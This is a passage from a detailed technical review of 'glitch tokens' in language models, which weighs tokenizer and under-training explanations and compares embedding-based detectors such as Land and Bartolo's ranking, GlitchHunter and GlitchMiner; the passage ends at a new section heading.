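Using the centroid to look for glitch tokens in GPT2-xl would have produced a list of very common tokens, such as " It", " That" and " There".

Rumbelow and Watkins then suggested that closeness to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat. In their experiment, they gave each model three examples of a string being repeated, followed by one of 85 anomalous tokens or 100 ordinary words. GPT2-xl repeated 43 of the anomalous tokens and 98 of the ordinary words, GPT2-small repeated 18 and 82, and GPT-J repeated 17 and 100. The suggestion fits these results, but it was based on them and was not tested on a fourth model. GPT2-xl also failed on about half of the anomalous tokens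 even though they were far from its centroid, so something else must be able to cause the failure.

A reader pointed out that the pattern resembled hubness, a known effect in which a few points become the nearest neighbors of a disproportionate share of the others as the number of dimensions grows. Under certain assumptions, these hubs lie near the centroid. Music retrieval researchers had seen the same effect when one Joni Mitchell song kept coming up as similar to unrelated songs. Hubness explains why a handful of tokens turned up next to so many cluster centers, which is how Rumbelow and Watkins came across them. It doesn't predict which tokens will be hubs or explain why a model should be unable to repeat them, and it would occur without any tokenizer.

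Another reader offered the "interior conjecture", which does imply a failure to repeat. Picture all the output embeddings as a cloud of points. The conjecture is that a glitch token lies inside the cloud, so that its embedding is a weighted average of other embeddings:

e₀ = a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + aₙeₙ

where the a's are positive and add up to one. If h is the model's final vector, the token's score is

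h·e₀ = a₁(h·e₁) + a₂(h·e₂) + … + aₙ(h·eₙ)

If a token's output embedding is a weighted average of other tokens' embeddings, its score is the same weighted average of their scores. In the earlier example, where two tokens scored 2.5 and −1, a token halfway between them would score 0.75. An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so some other token always scores at least as high. At temperature zero, a model outputs the top-scoring token, so it can never output a token strictly inside the cloud.

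Checking directly whether a point lies inside a cloud is hard in the 4,096 dimensions of GPT-J's embeddings, so the reader instead drew 3 million random directions and recorded which token lay furthest along each. A token inside the cloud would never be the furthest. In a control with randomly generated embeddings, every token was furthest along at least 16 directions. With GPT-J's real embeddings, 510 tokens, about 1% of the vocabulary, were never furthest. These included 85 of the 133 weird tokens (64%).

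The overlap is striking, but it doesn't establish the conjecture. A token that never won in 3 million draws may still be on the outside of the cloud, because the directions in which it would win may be rare. Of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are keyboard characters such as digits, letters and punctuation, 72 never won either, and GPT-J must be able to write these to be useful. Some weird tokens did win, so they can't lie inside the cloud. The published distances for GPT2-xl also refute the conjecture as a general rule. The token furthest from the centroid was "rawdownload", one of the anomalous tokens, and the point furthest from a cloud's centroid must be on the outside of the cloud.

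The geometric guesses describe where these tokens ended up after training in particular models. None of them explains why these tokens in particular ended up there, although the reader who proposed the interior conjecture thought that every token missing from the training data might end up inside the cloud.

### Usernames and leftovers

The first post, too, gave missing training data as a possible, partial explanation. OpenAI built the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3 from scraped web text but selected the models' training text more carefully. Strings common only in the text used for the vocabulary would then be under-trained.

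The strings do seem to come from obscure parts of the web. " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and several others are the names of Reddit users who posted in r/counting, a forum where people take turns counting upward. One of the most active, davidjl123, has 163,477 posts there, according to Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. Other strings come from the code of online shops, from the logs of video games such as Kerbal Space Program and Minecraft, and from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons.

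A second mechanism produces under-trained tokens even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text. Byte-pair encoding builds long tokens by merging shorter ones, and it keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary. In the earlier example with "carp", "car" and "tar", if "car" had occurred only inside "carp", the third merge would have turned every "car" into part of "carp", and "car" would have stayed in the vocabulary unused. GPT-2's vocabulary has many of these leftovers. One is " TheNitrome" (token 42,089), which is contained in " TheNitromeFan" (token 42,090). Rumbelow and Watkins found more than a dozen such nested families, including five anomalous tokens that end in "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint". A leftover can also be part of a common word. The token " practition" occurs only 13 times in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, mostly in misspellings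 and in "practitioning", because "practitioner" and "practitioners" have their own tokens.

For the 133 original tokens, the explanation is post hoc. Rumbelow and Watkins had the list before they had the explanation, and the search for the strings' sources came later still. Finding a source is also weak evidence for the explanation. BPE only merges strings that are common in the text used to build the vocabulary, so every long token must have been common somewhere, and a successful search mostly confirms how BPE works. Supporting the explanation also requires evidence that the string was rare in GPT-3's training data, which OpenAI has never published.

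The two mechanisms have different consequences for other models. If mismatched text causes glitch tokens, a model trained on the same text as its tokenizer should have few of them. If leftover tokens are the cause, that model should still have glitch tokens.

### New tokenizer, old strings

OpenAI unintentionally tested the explanation when it gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a new tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Adam Yedidia described the result in *SmartyHeaderCode* a couple of months after the first post. The new tokenizer splits " SolidGoldMagikarp" into " Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp", all of them common, and GPT-4 repeats the name without trouble. Almost all of the old glitch tokens had likewise stopped causing failures. The exception he reports is " davidjl", which the new vocabulary keeps as a single token. Willison describes GPT-4 reading it as "jndl", "jspb" or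 "JDL".

This counts against any explanation based on the strings themselves, such as the idea that the models had learned to avoid usernames. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3 in much more than its tokenizer, so its normal handling of " SolidGoldMagikarp" could have another cause. Its continued failure on " davidjl" makes that less likely, but this evidence comes from only one token.

The explanation also implies that a new vocabulary built in the same way should contain new glitch tokens. Yedidia checked the tokens from 98,000 to 99,999 that were made only of Roman letters and spaces, and found three that the models could not repeat: "SmartyHeaderCode", "APolynomial" and " davidjl". In May 2023, Martin Fell went through tokens 70,000 to 97,999 for *A Search for More ChatGPT / GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 “Unspeakable” Glitch Tokens*. He asked ChatGPT to repeat them in lists of 200, left out most word endings,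 and listed 49 that it had difficulty repeating.

These searches confirm only the loosest kind of prediction, that some tokens in the new vocabulary would fail, and the explanation didn't identify which ones. Yedidia searched the end of the vocabulary because the tokens there are rarer, which has some connection to the explanation. But Fell started at token 70,000 because one interesting token, " petertodd", had been about three quarters of the way through the old list.

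Fell found two sets of three consecutive tokens that are better evidence for the tokenizer explanation than the total. The first was " ForCanBeConverted", " ForCanBeConvertedToF" and " ForCanBeConvertedToForeach", numbered 80,369 to 80,371, and the second ran from "useRal" to "useRalativeImagePath". Fell wasn't sure why they existed, but the tokenizer explanation accounts for them. If the shorter strings occur almost only inside the longest one, BPE creates all three in quick succession, and the first two then rarely appear in tokenized text. Readers had already worked out this mechanism from GPT-2's vocabulary, so nobody had to adjust it to fit Fell's triplets.

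Yedidia also proposed a rival explanation, that a model fails on any text that is unlikely enough and a glitch token is just a short way to write such text. To test this, he had GPT-2 build a string by repeatedly choosing the least likely next token, excluding the known anomalous ones. GPT-2 could not repeat the resulting string, which began "Archdemoniferationarnaev", although it could copy random letters of about the same length, so the rival explanation had produced a new failure. But the string still contained two tokens from the list of 241 "merely confused" tokens, "arnaev" and "oppable", and "arnaev" was in the part that GPT-2 got wrong. GPT-4 easily repeated "blasphournemouth", an unlikely combination that Yedidia made up, and had slight trouble only when the context led it to expect "blasphemes".

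### Same tokenizer, different training data

A better test keeps the vocabulary fixed and changes the training text. Model developers have done this many times because reusing a tokenizer is convenient. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) counted the glitch tokens in such models. They ranked the tokens in each vocabulary by a number computed from the embeddings, prompted the model to repeat the top 2%, and treated a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of 1% or more.

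| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed / tested | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | 49 / 999 | 4.9% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 / 999 | 6.7% |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 / 999 | 10.3% |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 / 999 | 20.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 / 993 | 1.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | Pythia 6.7B | 14 / 993 | 1.4% |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 7B | 178 / 993 | 17.9% |

GPT-J and Phi-2 use GPT-2's tokenizer but were trained on different text. The GPT-NeoX tokenizer was built from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and GPT-NeoX and Pythia were trained on the Pile as well. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but was trained on different data. In both halves of the table, the models whose training data differed from their tokenizer's have more glitch tokens, as the mismatch explanation implies.

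GPT-J can also be compared with GPT-NeoX, which was trained on similar text, also from the Pile, but uses a different tokenizer. The share of tested tokens that were broken was 1.0% in GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer was built from the Pile, and 20.0% in GPT-J, whose tokenizer was borrowed.

The few failures that remain in GPT-NeoX and Pythia fit the second mechanism. Land and Bartolo's examples for both are "FFIRMED", " taxp" and " affidav", evidently fragments of "AFFIRMED", "taxpayer" and "affidavit". They picked these examples by hand, but matching the two bodies of text seems to have removed the usernames and left the fragments.

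The tokenizer explanation fits " SolidGoldMagikarp", which is a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not in the GPT-2 models, whose tokenizer created it. The string is the same in all of these models, so its oddness can't explain the difference.

These counts pass the date test, because nobody had them when the explanation appeared in 2023. They also favor the tokenizer explanation over its rivals. A larger vocabulary can hold more junk tokens, but that can't explain a difference between models that share a vocabulary, and the geometric guesses don't explain why the number of glitch tokens would depend on the training text. However, the prediction covered only the direction of the difference, and nobody published it in advance. Land and Bartolo suggested the mismatch as a likely reason after they had counted the tokens.

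The models differ in more than their training text. GPT-J is several times larger than either GPT-2 model, and its input and output embeddings are separate while GPT-2's are tied, so it required a different ranking. The ranking probably matters little, since four versions of it each gave 49 confirmed tokens in GPT-2 Medium. Pythia and OLMo are more closely matched, with nearly the same size and the same type of embeddings, and the gap between them is wider than the gap between GPT-J and the GPT-2 models.

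### Pairs that should match

The same counts are a problem for the explanation because some models from the same family have dissimilar numbers of glitch tokens. Models in a family usually share a tokenizer and are likely to have trained on similar text, so if the explanation is right, their numbers should be similar.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B and 7B | 3,161 / 5,117 (61.8%) | 800 / 5,117 (15.6%) |
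| Command R and R+ | 306 / 5,012 (6.1%) | 75 / 5,012 (1.5%) |
| Qwen1.5 32B and 72B Chat | 2,450 / 2,966 (82.6%) | 2,047 / 2,968 (69.0%) |
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | 556 / 2,540 (21.9%) | 462 / 2,540 (18.2%) |
| Llama 2 7B and 70B | 20 / 639 (3.1%) | 32 / 639 (5.0%) |

The smaller Gemma and Command R models each have four times as many confirmed tokens as their larger counterparts. The choice of ranking doesn't explain the Gemma gap. Land and Bartolo tried three alternative rankings and got 2,889 to 3,310 confirmed tokens for the 2B model and 797 to 802 for the 7B model.

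Where a larger model fails on fewer tokens, the reason may be that developers often train larger models on more text, which gives a rare token more chances to occur, or that a larger model learns more from each occurrence. But the tokenizer explanation as stated in 2023 includes neither reason, and in the Llama 2 and GPT-2 pairs the larger model has slightly more failures. Until someone measures how often each token occurred in training and how many occurrences each model needs, adding these reasons only adjusts the explanation to fit known results.

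The family pairs also weaken part of the natural experiment. GPT-J has about four times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 Medium, but two models from the same family can evidently differ by that much, so this comparison alone is weak evidence for an effect of mismatched text. OLMo has about 13 times as many as Pythia and 18 times as many as GPT-NeoX. These differences are much larger than any within the family pairs, so the case for the explanation depends mainly on OLMo.

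There is also direct evidence for half of the mechanism, that one repetitive file can be enough to put a useless token in the vocabulary. The text used to build the tokenizer for StarCoder2, an open model for writing code, is public. Land and Bartolo traced several of the tokenizer's under-trained tokens to a single document that repeats a very long made-up variable name. Another, "Ostschwizertütsch", came from one file of solutions to a word game with entries sorted by Swiss German dialect.

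### Naming the tokens in advance

The hardest test of the explanation is to name glitch tokens before trying them, in a model whose weights are private. Land and Bartolo did this for Claude 2.1. Anthropic had released some tools for Claude 2's tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could search its vocabulary for long tokens contained in even longer ones, which the leftover mechanism makes suspect. Their candidates included "TrileptonPatTuple", which is part of "TrileptonPatTupleMC", and "BFrontend", which is part of "DVBFrontend". They then asked the model to reformat code containing a list of "passwords" and to copy each one exactly. Claude 2.1 failed on some of the candidates. None of them caused failures in the Claude 3 models, which Anthropic's software indicates have a different tokenizer.

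The Claude 2.1 result passes the date and construction tests and reaches the middle grade on detail, because it specifies the input. But Land and Bartolo don't report how many candidates they tried, so "some" could mean most of a short list or a few from a long one. They also don't report how often long tokens chosen at random fail. The result tests only the leftover mechanism, because nobody compared Claude's training text with the text used to build its tokenizer.

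Their test on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is weaker evidence than it appears because it didn't use a new set of cases. They took candidate tokens from open models that share OpenAI's tokenizer, including " ForCanBeConverted", "$PostalCodesNL", "useRalative" and " typingsJapgolly", and found that every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of the candidates. But Fell had published all four of those tokens a year earlier, in a list made by prompting ChatGPT. The test does usefully show that searching open models with the same tokenizer leads to the same bad tokens.

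GPT-4o has another new tokenizer, with a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. Land and Bartolo again found under-trained tokens by analyzing the vocabulary alone, including several that seem to come from Chinese lottery advertisements. They also used under-trained tokens as evidence of a model's origin. A leak had suggested that Mistral's closed "medium" model derived from Llama 2, and the model did fail to repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2 models.

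GPT-5, released in August 2025, still had glitch tokens even though their cause had already been diagnosed. OpenAI published the weights of a smaller model, gpt-oss, in the same month. OpenAI's description of the model, *gpt-oss*, states that its tokenizer is GPT-4o's with added tokens for a chat format. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, an analysis from September 2025, used the open model's embeddings to choose tokens for testing GPT-5. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 replied with a Malayalam word. The analysis then took the Chinese tokens with the largest embeddings, mostly phrases from gambling and adult websites, and asked GPT-5 to translate each one four times. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, GPT-5 translated 18 correctly every time and 19 wrongly every time. Claude 4, which uses a different tokenizer, always translated them correctly.

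Anyone who knew that OpenAI had kept the tokenizer could have predicted that GPT-5 would have trouble with these phrases. The simplest version of the mismatch explanation also implies that the phrases were absent from training, which fits the evidence less well. About 936 tokens in gpt-oss had the very small embeddings expected of tokens absent from training, but these were reserved special tokens and a few unused bytes, not lottery slogans. GPT-5 must also have been trained on the phrases that it translated reliably. An odd string in the vocabulary is therefore only a candidate glitch token, and whether it causes trouble depends on how much the model trained on it.

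*GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes repairing glitch tokens by "local retokenization" while leaving the model's weights frozen. Splitting a string differently in an unchanged model is a cleaner test than comparing GPT-3 with GPT-4. If the model can then repeat the string, the fault lay in the single token, but the repair alone wouldn't show that a lack of training caused the fault.

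## Can glitch tokens be found in advance from a model's embeddings?

Land and Bartolo looked for signs of under-training in a model's embeddings, because a token's odd appearance doesn't reliably show whether the model can use it. Their indicators score every token, so researchers can identify likely glitch tokens before prompting the model.

### What training does to an unused token

An unused token's input embedding gets no gradient, so in a model with separate input and output embeddings, only weight decay changes it. In the usual form of weight decay, each step multiplies the embedding by

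1 − (learning rate × decay)

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, each step without the token multiplies the embedding's length by 0.99997. After 500,000 such steps, the embedding has 0.99997^500,000, or about 0.0000003, of its starting length. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which slows the shrinkage. But even if the average rate were half as high, the embedding would end up at about 1/1,800 of its starting length.

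The same arithmetic applies to tokens that are rare but not absent. Each occurrence updates the token's embedding, and weight decay then shrinks the effect of that update until the next occurrence. At the constant rate above, the embedding of a token that appears every 1,000 steps loses about 3% of its length between occurrences, while that of a token that appears every 100,000 steps loses about 95%. Among rare tokens, embedding length should therefore rise with frequency.

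Output embeddings, by contrast, change at every step. If h is the model's final vector and p is the probability that the model gives to an unused token, a plain gradient step changes that token's output embedding by

−(learning rate) × p × h

Each step moves an unused token's embedding away from h, so over many steps it moves away from the average final vector. All unused tokens move away from the same vectors, so they end up pointing in a similar direction. A token that occurs in the text also moves toward h whenever it comes next, and the contexts where this happens differ from token to token.

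Suppose two unused tokens start with output embeddings (0.1, 0.1) and (0, −0.2), and the final vectors at three successive steps are (3, 1), (2, −1) and (4, 0). If the learning rate times p is 0.1 at every step (far more than in real training), both tokens move by −0.1 × (9, 0), or (−0.9, 0), and end at (−0.8, 0.1) and (−0.9, −0.2). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, rises from −0.71 to 0.94.

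### Two indicators

For models with separate input and output embeddings, Land and Bartolo rank tokens by the norm of the input embedding. For token i, with an input embedding of d numbers, this is

‖eᵢ‖ = √(eᵢ₁² + eᵢ₂² + … + eᵢd²)

The shortest embeddings are the most suspect. This doesn't work for tied embeddings, which have no reason to shrink to zero because the output updates also move them. For tied models, they use direction instead. They average the output embeddings of m tokens that are known to be unused,

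u = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₘ) / m

and then compute each token's cosine distance from that average:

Cᵢ = 1 − (eᵢ · u) / (‖eᵢ‖ × ‖u‖)

The distance is 0 for a vector that points the same way as u, 1 for one at a right angle and 2 for one that points the opposite way. Tokens with low scores are again the most suspect.

The reference tokens can be placeholders that developers reserved but never used, or spare rows in the embedding table beyond the end of the vocabulary. Some vocabularies also have tokens for the eleven highest byte values, which never occur in UTF-8, the standard way of storing text as bytes. Having to supply reference tokens makes the method less automatic. But these tokens only have to be unused, so the indicator can be built without a list of glitch tokens, which helps it on the construction test.

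Land and Bartolo's derivation also helps explain the early findings about embedding geometry. GPT2-small and GPT2-xl both have tied embeddings, but their anomalous tokens lay close to the centroid in one model and far from it in the other. The derivation implies that unused tokens share a direction but doesn't determine their distance from the centroid, so it is compatible with both results. Both distances were already known, so this explanation is post hoc.

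Cosine distance may miss differences between output embeddings if they all share a large common part. Adding the same vector c to every output embedding adds h · c to every score, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so a large c does not increase the model's loss. But it makes the embeddings point in nearly the same direction. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but after adding (10, 10) to both, their cosine similarity is above 0.99.

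Land and Bartolo noticed very similar embeddings in the Gemma models and tried two corrections. One subtracts the average embedding from every token's embedding, and the other removes the direction along which the embeddings vary most. Neither consistently improved the results across seven models, so they kept the simpler formula. Picking the best version for each model would have added a free parameter.

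### From a ranking to a confirmed glitch token

Before ranking tokens, Land and Bartolo remove those that they can't test with ordinary text. Some stand for part of a character and don't decode to a valid string. Others are unreachable, meaning that decoding the token to a string and tokenizing that string produces a different token or several tokens. Command R, for example, has more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens. Their embeddings show that they are untrained, but users can't trigger them by typing an emoji.

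Land and Bartolo then take the most suspect 2% of the remaining tokens and try to make the model produce each one. They use three prompts:

- a device that repeats its input exactly, with 19 examples of the token going in and coming out;
- a question about what the token means, after an example in which the answer begins by quoting the string;
- a text that consists of the token repeated over and over.

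The model generates three tokens at temperature zero for each of the three prompts. Land and Bartolo record the highest probability it gives to the right token at any point in these outputs. They count the token as confirmed if that probability is below 1%.

This is a strict test for glitch tokens. If a model gives the right token a probability of 20% and another token 60%, it will output the wrong one at temperature zero, but the right token still counts as normal. Land and Bartolo used the same 2% and 1% cut-offs for all 24 models in their main results, so they did not fit either one to an individual model's glitch tokens.

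A fixed 2% cutoff is probably too small for some models. In Qwen1.5 32B, 82.6% of the candidates were confirmed, so there are probably more glitch tokens just beyond the cutoff.

### The check on OLMo

The number of confirmed candidates doesn't show how good a ranking is, because tokens outside the top 2% might fail just as often. Land and Bartolo checked whether they do in OLMo v1.7 by running the repetition test on every token it can be applied to.

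| Tokens | Tested | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2% by the indicator | 993 | 175 | 17.6% |
| All others | 48,582 | 16 | 0.03% |
| Total | 49,575 | 191 | 0.39% |

The top 2% of tokens (993 candidates) contained about 92% of the 191 confirmed glitch tokens. A candidate was 46 times as likely to fail as a token picked at random. The highest possible ratio was about 50, which would have required the candidates to include every confirmed glitch token.

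The main results give 178 confirmed tokens for OLMo instead of 175. The difference probably comes from the choice of indicator, since a separate comparison gave 175 with the input norm and 178 with cosine distance after subtracting the average embedding. Using 178 would raise the share found from 92% to 93%.

The indicator is much better at narrowing the search than at labeling individual tokens. OLMo could produce 818 of the 993 candidates with a probability of at least 1%, so these were false positives. Failures were concentrated at the lowest scores, where Land and Bartolo found no false positives. A stricter cut-off would therefore give fewer false positives but miss more failures.

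OLMo's training data are public, so Land and Bartolo could also compare the indicators with how often each token occurred in the first pass through the data. They report a strong correlation over ten orders of magnitude but give no coefficient in the text. The correlation is direct evidence that the indicators measure training frequency, which had been only an inference for most models.

The derivation explains only part of this correlation. A token that occurs in every training step has no gap in which its embedding could shrink, so the decay argument doesn't predict a difference in norm between common and very common tokens. The input norm still rises with frequency among common tokens, so that rise must have another cause.

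The OLMo check passes the construction test because computing the scores requires neither the training counts nor the prompt results. It gets the middle grade on the detail test because it identifies tokens but not the model's output. Its main limit is that it covers only one model. For the other 23, these results don't show how many failures lay outside the top 2%.

### Does failing to repeat a token define a glitch token?

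The 92% figure depends on counting only tokens that the model almost never repeats. Other researchers use broader definitions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, asked models to repeat each token, spell it with hyphens between the letters and give its length, and counted it as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, tested only repetition, using three prompts, and counted a token if the model's top choice was wrong on all three.

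All three groups tested a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Work | A token counts if | Glitch tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | its probability stays below 1% on every repetition prompt | 20 among 639 candidates |
| Wu and colleagues | the model's top choice is wrong on every repetition prompt | at least 532 |
| Li and colleagues | the model fails at repetition, spelling or length | about 2,300 in a vocabulary of 32,000 |

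The last number follows from the share of glitch tokens that Li and colleagues report. The first number comes from the base model and the other two from the chat version, but the definitions surely account for most of the difference.

The three-task definition of a glitch token is too broad for testing whether under-training explains glitch tokens. A model receives text as tokens rather than letters, so it can miscount the letters even in a well-trained token. Llama 2 gave the length of "Bitmap" as 7 instead of 6, and its larger version gave the length of "findViewById" as 11 instead of 12. The larger version also repeated the common German word "wurden" as "werden".

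Li and colleagues then counted how often such tokens occur in three public collections of instructions and chatbot conversations. On average, they made up more than 2% of the text in each. Tokens that common are unlikely to have been missing from training. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models use the same tokenizer but shared only about a third of their combined glitch tokens, so much of what the three tasks detect is specific to one model.

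Later work has kept the broad definition. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced GlitchQuiz, a set of tests, in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, and report that it detects glitch tokens more comprehensively than earlier methods. *GlitchPatch* uses it to test repetition, spelling and length, and counts 17.17% of Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's as glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo typically found severe under-training in 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. An embedding ranking could therefore identify under-trained tokens correctly and still miss most of the tokens that GlitchQuiz detects.

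Testing only whether a model can repeat a token misses some real failures. Land and Bartolo acknowledge that a token can pass their test and still cause wrong behavior elsewhere, because their prompts repeat the token many times and their threshold is low. A model can also copy a token without knowing what it means, which a repetition prompt doesn't test. *GlitchPatch* gives the example of "fortawesome", a single token that a model took for a fort-building game, though it correctly described a library of icons when the question had a space after "fort".

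A token that had plenty of training can also fail the repetition test. Some control tokens, such as the marker for the start of a text, occur only in the input, so the model never learns to produce them. Land and Bartolo also mention models so biased toward English that they translate a foreign word instead of repeating it. In both cases, Land and Bartolo consider the embeddings a better guide than the prompts.

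### Failures that the derivation explains

The input embeddings of untrained tokens shrink toward zero only if weight decay applies to them. The first version of OLMo had no weight decay, so these embeddings would have kept their starting length. Their norms were indeed not near zero, and Land and Bartolo had to use output embeddings instead. OLMo v1.7 applies weight decay to its embeddings, and the input norms of its untrained tokens are close to zero.

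Comparing these two versions is close to an experimental test of the indicator, because the signal appeared when the developers introduced its supposed cause. But the versions may differ in other ways, and the comparison tests only the link from training to embeddings, not whether a short embedding makes a token fail.

GPT-NeoX and Pythia fall between the two OLMo versions. Their software applies weight decay only to weights that the model uses in a given step, so an unused embedding keeps its starting value. The starting values are small, and the norm still predicts under-training fairly well. Land and Bartolo gave this explanation after noticing the unexpected norms, so it is post hoc. But anyone can check how the software applies weight decay without looking at the norms, which leaves little room to adjust the explanation to fit them.

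The start-of-text token in AI21's Jamba model is another expected exception. Its embedding shows clear signs of training, yet when asked to repeat the token, the model gives it a probability of about one in a hundred million. Land and Bartolo had already said that the input norm would not flag tokens that occur only as inputs, because such tokens have well-trained input embeddings.

### Failures that it doesn't explain

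Jamba is also the hardest case for the method. Only 6 of its 1,280 candidates were confirmed, and the model often gave the right token a probability unusually close to one. Jamba combines the transformer design used in most language models with another called Mamba, and Land and Bartolo suggest this combination may be why the probabilities are so high. They don't explain how the architecture would allow a model to repeat under-trained tokens.

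A simpler possibility is that Jamba has very few under-trained tokens among its ordinary vocabulary. Taking the top 2% of a ranking always produces candidates, even if nothing is wrong with them. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know how often Jamba's candidates occurred in its training data. If they were almost absent, then under-training doesn't lead to failed repetition in Jamba as it usually does.

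Rankings are noisy in ordinary transformers too. In OLMo, 16 tokens outside the top 2% of scores failed the repetition test, and hundreds inside the top 2% passed. The derivation doesn't explain why one token fails and another with a similar score passes. Land and Bartolo call the output-based indicators heuristic because they rest on a working hypothesis about how models represent unused tokens.

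### Looking for clusters

GlitchHunter, the detector that Li and colleagues built, starts from the observation that glitch tokens tend to lie close together in embedding space. They saw this pattern after collecting glitch tokens by prompting, and illustrate it with a two-dimensional map of Llama 2's tokens. The detector works as follows:

1. Connect each token to its 50 nearest neighbors, with stronger links between closer tokens.
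2. Divide this network into clusters.
3. Test a sample of 5% of the tokens in each cluster.
4. Discard clusters whose samples contain no glitch tokens, and repeat the process on the tokens that remain until no more clusters drop out.

On average across eight models, 99.44% of the tokens GlitchHunter returned were glitch tokens by the three-task definition, and it found 63.20% of all such tokens. It used about a quarter of the text that testing every token would require.

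The methods GlitchHunter was compared with were weak, and did not include Land and Bartolo's. Two of them labeled a random half of the vocabulary as glitch tokens, one after removing common English words. The other should have found about half of the glitch tokens, but its published share is close to 39% for every model. Either its random samples or the totals used to calculate the shares must be wrong, and an error in the totals would also affect GlitchHunter's 63.20%.

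Clustering and under-training are compatible explanations. If weight decay shrinks the input embeddings of unused tokens toward zero, those embeddings end up close together. Unused output embeddings that share a direction are also close in angle. The under-training account therefore implies some clustering and predicts where the cluster should be, while GlitchHunter has to find it by testing samples.

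### Looking for uncertainty

GlitchMiner, built by Wu and colleagues, looks for tokens that leave the model unsure what to write. It measures this by entropy. If the model gives token v the probability p(v) as its next output, the entropy is

H = −(sum of p(v) × log p(v) over all tokens v)

Wu and colleagues expected glitch tokens to produce high entropy in a repetition prompt, and on average they did in all ten models tested. Entropy is higher when probability is spread more evenly across the possible outputs. With four possible outputs, it is about 0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the others have 1% each, and about 1.39 if each has a probability of 25%.

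The search starts from one token and considers its 32 nearest neighbors in embedding space. GlitchMiner estimates the entropy for each neighbor t from the entropy and gradient at the current token c:

H(t) ≈ H(c) + (gradient of H at c) · (eₜ − e_c)

This is the same kind of linear approximation that FGSM uses on images. GlitchMiner tests the eight neighbors with the highest estimated entropy, then moves to the one with the highest measured entropy. Larger neighborhoods generally led to fewer glitch tokens among the first 1,000 tested, as expected if the approximation gets worse with distance.

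A search based on entropy can miss glitch tokens that the model gets wrong with high confidence. If the model is asked to repeat another string and gives "distribute" a probability of 99%, it has failed the task, but its entropy is low. GlitchMiner could find such a token only if it were near high-entropy tokens in embedding space.

### The three detectors on the same models

Wu and colleagues compared all three methods on ten models, using their own definition of a glitch token. The table gives the number of glitch tokens among the first 2,000 tokens that each method selected.

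| Model | GlitchHunter | Land and Bartolo's ranking | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Llama 2 7B | 126 | 186 | 532 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 180 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Qwen2 7B | 191 | 1,842 | 1,847 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35 | 984 | 1,019 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 45 | 983 | 1,089 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 44 | 496 | 516 |
| Phi-3 mini | 55 | 489 | 517 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 19 | 130 | 302 |
| Mistral Nemo | 79 | 918 | 976 |

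GlitchHunter does far worse here than in its own evaluation. On Mistral 7B, its success rate is about 1%, which is no better than picking tokens at random, since at least 302 of the roughly 32,000 tokens fail. Part of the reason is that the two evaluations define glitch tokens differently, and a model can easily repeat many tokens that it can't spell or measure. GlitchHunter also returns a set of tokens rather than a ranking, so counting successes among the first 2,000 may not suit it.

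GlitchMiner found 10.7% more glitch tokens overall than the embedding ranking. About four fifths of that lead came from Llama 3.1, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and on the other seven models it found only 2.6% more. In shorter searches, the ranking sometimes found more. Among the first 1,000 tokens in Llama 3.1, the ranking found 664 glitch tokens and GlitchMiner found 568.

The comparison may understate how well embeddings can predict glitch tokens. Wu and colleagues describe Land and Bartolo's method only as a search for small norms. But Land and Bartolo use cosine distance for models with tied embeddings, including both Gemma models they tested. If Wu and colleagues ranked Gemma 2's tokens by norm, they used an indicator that Land and Bartolo would not have used for that model.

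Land and Bartolo's ranking is complete before the model answers any prompts, whereas GlitchMiner chooses eight tokens at a time and uses the model's responses to decide where to search next. GlitchMiner's approach is a sensible way to find more failures, but the ranking is a more direct test of whether embeddings reveal glitch tokens in advance.

The ranking did well on that test. Land and Bartolo first posted their method in May 2024, before several of these models were released, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, so its results on those models count as predictions. In Qwen2.5, all of the first 1,000 tokens in the ranking failed, compared with 75 of the first 1,000 that GlitchHunter chose. These results come from researchers who were trying to show that another method was better.

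Under-training is not a good guide to glitch tokens in Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Land and Bartolo had found few severely under-trained tokens in either model, and GlitchMiner found more than twice as many repetition failures in each as the norm-based ranking did. Some of the extra failures may be under-trained tokens that the norm ranked badly. Others could be well-trained tokens that the model confuses with similar ones, as when the larger Llama 2 turned "wurden" into "werden". Llama 2's training data are not public, so nobody outside Meta can count how often the extra tokens occurred in them.

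## Does under-training predict what a model does with a glitch token?

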